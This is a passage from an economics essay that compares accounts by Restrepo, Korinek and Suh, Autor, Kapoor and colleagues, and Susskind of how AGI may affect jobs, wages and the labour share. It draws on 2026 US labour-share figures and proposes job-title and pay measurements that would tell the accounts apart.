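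Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to, and be better off. In a competitive economy, nobody can gain by rearranging production like this, so total wages must be at least as high as in the zone.

Restrepo's result is consistent with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because it compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage falls to exactly what a person would produce without any capital, which is 36 per cent of the starting wage because workers rely on a lot of capital before the collapse. Restrepo's guarantee therefore only rules out a fall below what people could earn with their own skills alone, which may be much less than they earn now. Restrepo also notes that the argument fails if the zone and the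 AGI economy need the same land or energy, though AGI may help to expand the supply of both.

Fortune (2026) described Restrepo's paper as arguing that most human work won't be automated because the work isn't important enough. Restrepo presents this as a possibility for "much of today's work", and wages would not rise in the familiar jobs that survived this way.

The transition to this outcome could be gradual or abrupt. If computing power limits automation, AI takes over the least demanding tasks first and workers move gradually to others. If automation is instead limited by discovering how to automate each task, firms adopt each discovery immediately. Pay then drops suddenly for some workers, while those whose tasks AI can't yet do earn large temporary premiums. A high premium for a new job title could therefore be a sign of lasting expertise or a sign that AI will soon take over its tasks.

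### Scarce expertise and slow institutions

Autor and colleagues give a more hopeful account of how people keep their value. Each new specialism stops being scarce as more people learn it, but workers as a whole can still do well if new specialisms keep replacing old ones.

In this account, only people learn. With AI, a skill can also stop being scarce because a model has acquired it. An employer can then buy as much of the skill as computing power allows, and the premium ends even if only a few hundred people ever mastered it. The historical evidence can't show how quickly that will happen. Autor and colleagues found a mechanism that worked between 1940 and 2023, and it should keep working for as long as people learn some kinds of new work before machines do.

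In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than capability will. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of medicines, but clinical trials will still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI with electricity and the internet.

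They also see a growing gap in AI's performance between easy-to-verify tasks, where it has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. This gap matters for Esposito and Zhang's cost comparison because work that is hard to verify needs more human checking.

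If Kapoor and colleagues are right, new work stays human until AI can do it and employers have reorganised to use AI. If AI could do the work after three years and employers took another ten to adopt it, people would keep the work for 13 years. At an inflow of 0.4 per cent of workers a year, new work would then employ about 5 per cent of workers, compared with 1.2 per cent if people kept it for only three years.

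But institutional delay probably protects old jobs better than new ones. A hospital has to change its procedures, contracts and insurance before software can replace a radiologist. A company starting a new task has no procedures to change and nobody to dismiss, so it can give the task to AI immediately. Chicago Booth Review also cites research showing that people have taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. The research measures use, which can spread much faster than reorganisation, but it suggests that the delay may be shorter than it was for electricity.

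We also can't infer from a delay where the change will end. Kapoor and colleagues don't forecast how many jobs will remain, though they plan to study the disruption of labour markets. Their claim about pace is compatible with either Restrepo's or Autor's account of the long run.

### Work that customers or the law reserve for people

People might keep some jobs even if AI could do them better. Korinek and Suh borrow the term "nostalgic jobs" for roles such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which society may prefer to leave to people. In their model, if there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

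As a rough illustration, their formulas imply that if society reserves 10 per cent of tasks for people, wages stay above the return on capital as long as capital per worker exceeds 9 units, about twice the starting level. If capital grows to ten times the starting level, wages rise to nearly five times what they were. Wages rise because customers want more of everything as they get richer, including the part only people can supply.

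This result depends on treating reserved work as a bottleneck. Restrepo would classify much of it as supplementary. Which classification is right depends on how people spend their money. If customers always spend 10 per cent of their income on services they insist on getting from a person, workers' share of income can't fall below 10 per cent, and their total pay grows with the economy. If customers want a fixed number of concerts and haircuts and won't pay ever more for them, the workers who provide them keep their jobs, but their share of income shrinks as the economy grows.

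Restrepo also doubts that the preference for people will hold. Suppose an AI system matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. Restrepo suggests that few patients would then insist on a human therapist, and that few parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". Korinek and Suh give two similar reasons why nostalgic jobs may be temporary. If AI judges become clearly fairer than human ones, it will be hard to justify leaving cases to people. And if robots become hard to tell from people, customers may not be able to act on their preference for human workers.

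These arguments are strongest where customers care about the result, such as a patient who wants to recover or a prisoner who wants a fair hearing. They are weaker where the person is part of what the customer is buying, as with a friend's wedding speech or a football match between people. Nobody has measured how much people spend on this second kind of work, but much of that spending already goes to long-established occupations, so reserved work can preserve paid roles without creating new ones.

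Legal requirements for human workers are firmer than customers' tastes, but governments can repeal them, and keeping them may eventually mean losing a lot of output. Korinek and Suh calculated what would happen if a government slowed automation to maximize wage growth in the 20-year AGI scenario. The government would step in after about 14 years, and wages would keep rising instead of collapsing. Little output would be lost at first, but eventually the economy would produce only a small fraction of what it could have.

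Kapoor and colleagues criticise some restrictions of this kind, arguing that resistance to driverless cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on AI legal advice protect the status quo and hold back progress. A rule that requires a person to sign off on a decision may be easier to defend, because it gives the public someone to hold responsible. But it may protect very few jobs, since one lawyer who signs a thousand AI-written contracts may have replaced dozens of others.

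### A job, a good wage and economic weight

These views often conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different outcomes. A person can have a job without earning a good wage, and workers can earn good wages while their share of income shrinks. In the table of Korinek and Suh's model, everyone has a job by assumption, yet the wage ranges from 36 to 119. In the row with the highest wage, workers get a much smaller share of income than they did at the start.

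| View | Jobs | Pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susskind | People do an ever smaller set of tasks | Falls towards the cost of the machine | Falls towards zero |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI scenarios | Everyone works, by assumption | Collapses to the return on capital | Falls towards zero |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Everyone works, by assumption | Rises with output | Declines slightly |
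| Restrepo | People keep some work | Has a ceiling set by the cost of computing power | Falls towards zero |
| Autor and colleagues | New specialisms replace lost tasks | Higher while expertise is scarce | New work helps to restore it |

The labour share is the portion of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, the total earned from production. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), this puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share fell because corporate profits grew considerably faster than pay, which doesn't mean that workers earned less.

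A narrower measure, which covers businesses outside farming, shows the same trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *Fed's Barr* (Reuters, 2026) gave 52.8 per cent for the second quarter, which the Bureau must since have revised upwards. The article also noted that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century.

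Susskind and Restrepo would both expect workers' share of income to fall, but most of this fall happened before generative AI. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs abroad. It describes automation as a more recent influence and AI as only a possible one. A quarterly record low is therefore weak evidence for either view. It is somewhat better evidence against complacency, because workers' share of income has continued to fall since 2022 even though employment has held up. Job counts alone would not show this decline.

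How much the economy depends on people's work matters even if they are paid well. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped, whereas in the AGI economy nobody would miss them. Workers the economy depends on have more bargaining power, and their pay doesn't depend on anyone's decision to share. In Restrepo's long run, most income goes to the owners of computing power, so living standards depend largely on who owns it or how governments redistribute the proceeds. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in the speech that Reuters covered that small businesses can share in the gains if competition makes AI cheap and widely available, but that more of the income will go to investors if a few companies dominate.

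### Measurements that would tell the views apart

Researchers can use job titles to tell which of these mechanisms is at work, but not to predict how capable AI will become. The most useful measure would be the share of new tasks that goes to people. To estimate it, researchers would have to list new activities from a source that doesn't depend on human job titles, such as firms' descriptions of new products and services, and then check how many of them appear in workers' write-ins. A falling share would support Susskind's account even if the number of new titles kept rising.

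Tracking how long new job titles last would also help, provided researchers record why each one disappears. A title that disappears because its skill has spread into other jobs fits Autor's account, while one that disappears because AI has taken over its tasks fits Susskind's. Repeated interviews about people's daily tasks could distinguish the two cases.

Pay data can distinguish Autor's view from Restrepo's. If scarce human expertise determines how much more new job titles pay, new titles should keep starting with extra pay, which should fall as more people learn the work. If computing power determines it, pay in titles whose tasks AI can do should follow the price of computing power, however few people have the skill. Testing this would require comparing each generation of titles the same number of years after they first appear.

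To study reserved work, researchers need to compare job titles that require a licence or a person's presence with otherwise similar titles that don't. If pay in the first group rises as customers get richer, the work behaves like a bottleneck, and reserving it can support wages. If employment holds steady but pay lags behind, Restrepo's description of supplementary work fits better.

Researchers could test the argument about slow institutions by comparing old and new firms. Companies founded since 2022 have few established routines to change. If they do without some job titles that older companies in the same industry still use, those jobs probably persist because the older companies are slow to change. If new companies hire for the same titles, people are still the better or cheaper choice.

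All of these tests need yearly data on individual workers, because the census index would miss short-lived work, the case that matters most. Work that lasted three years could appear and disappear between full editions without entering the index, and imputed employment would then miss it too. If the next full edition contains few new titles, AI may have created little new work, or it may have created a lot of work that people kept only briefly.
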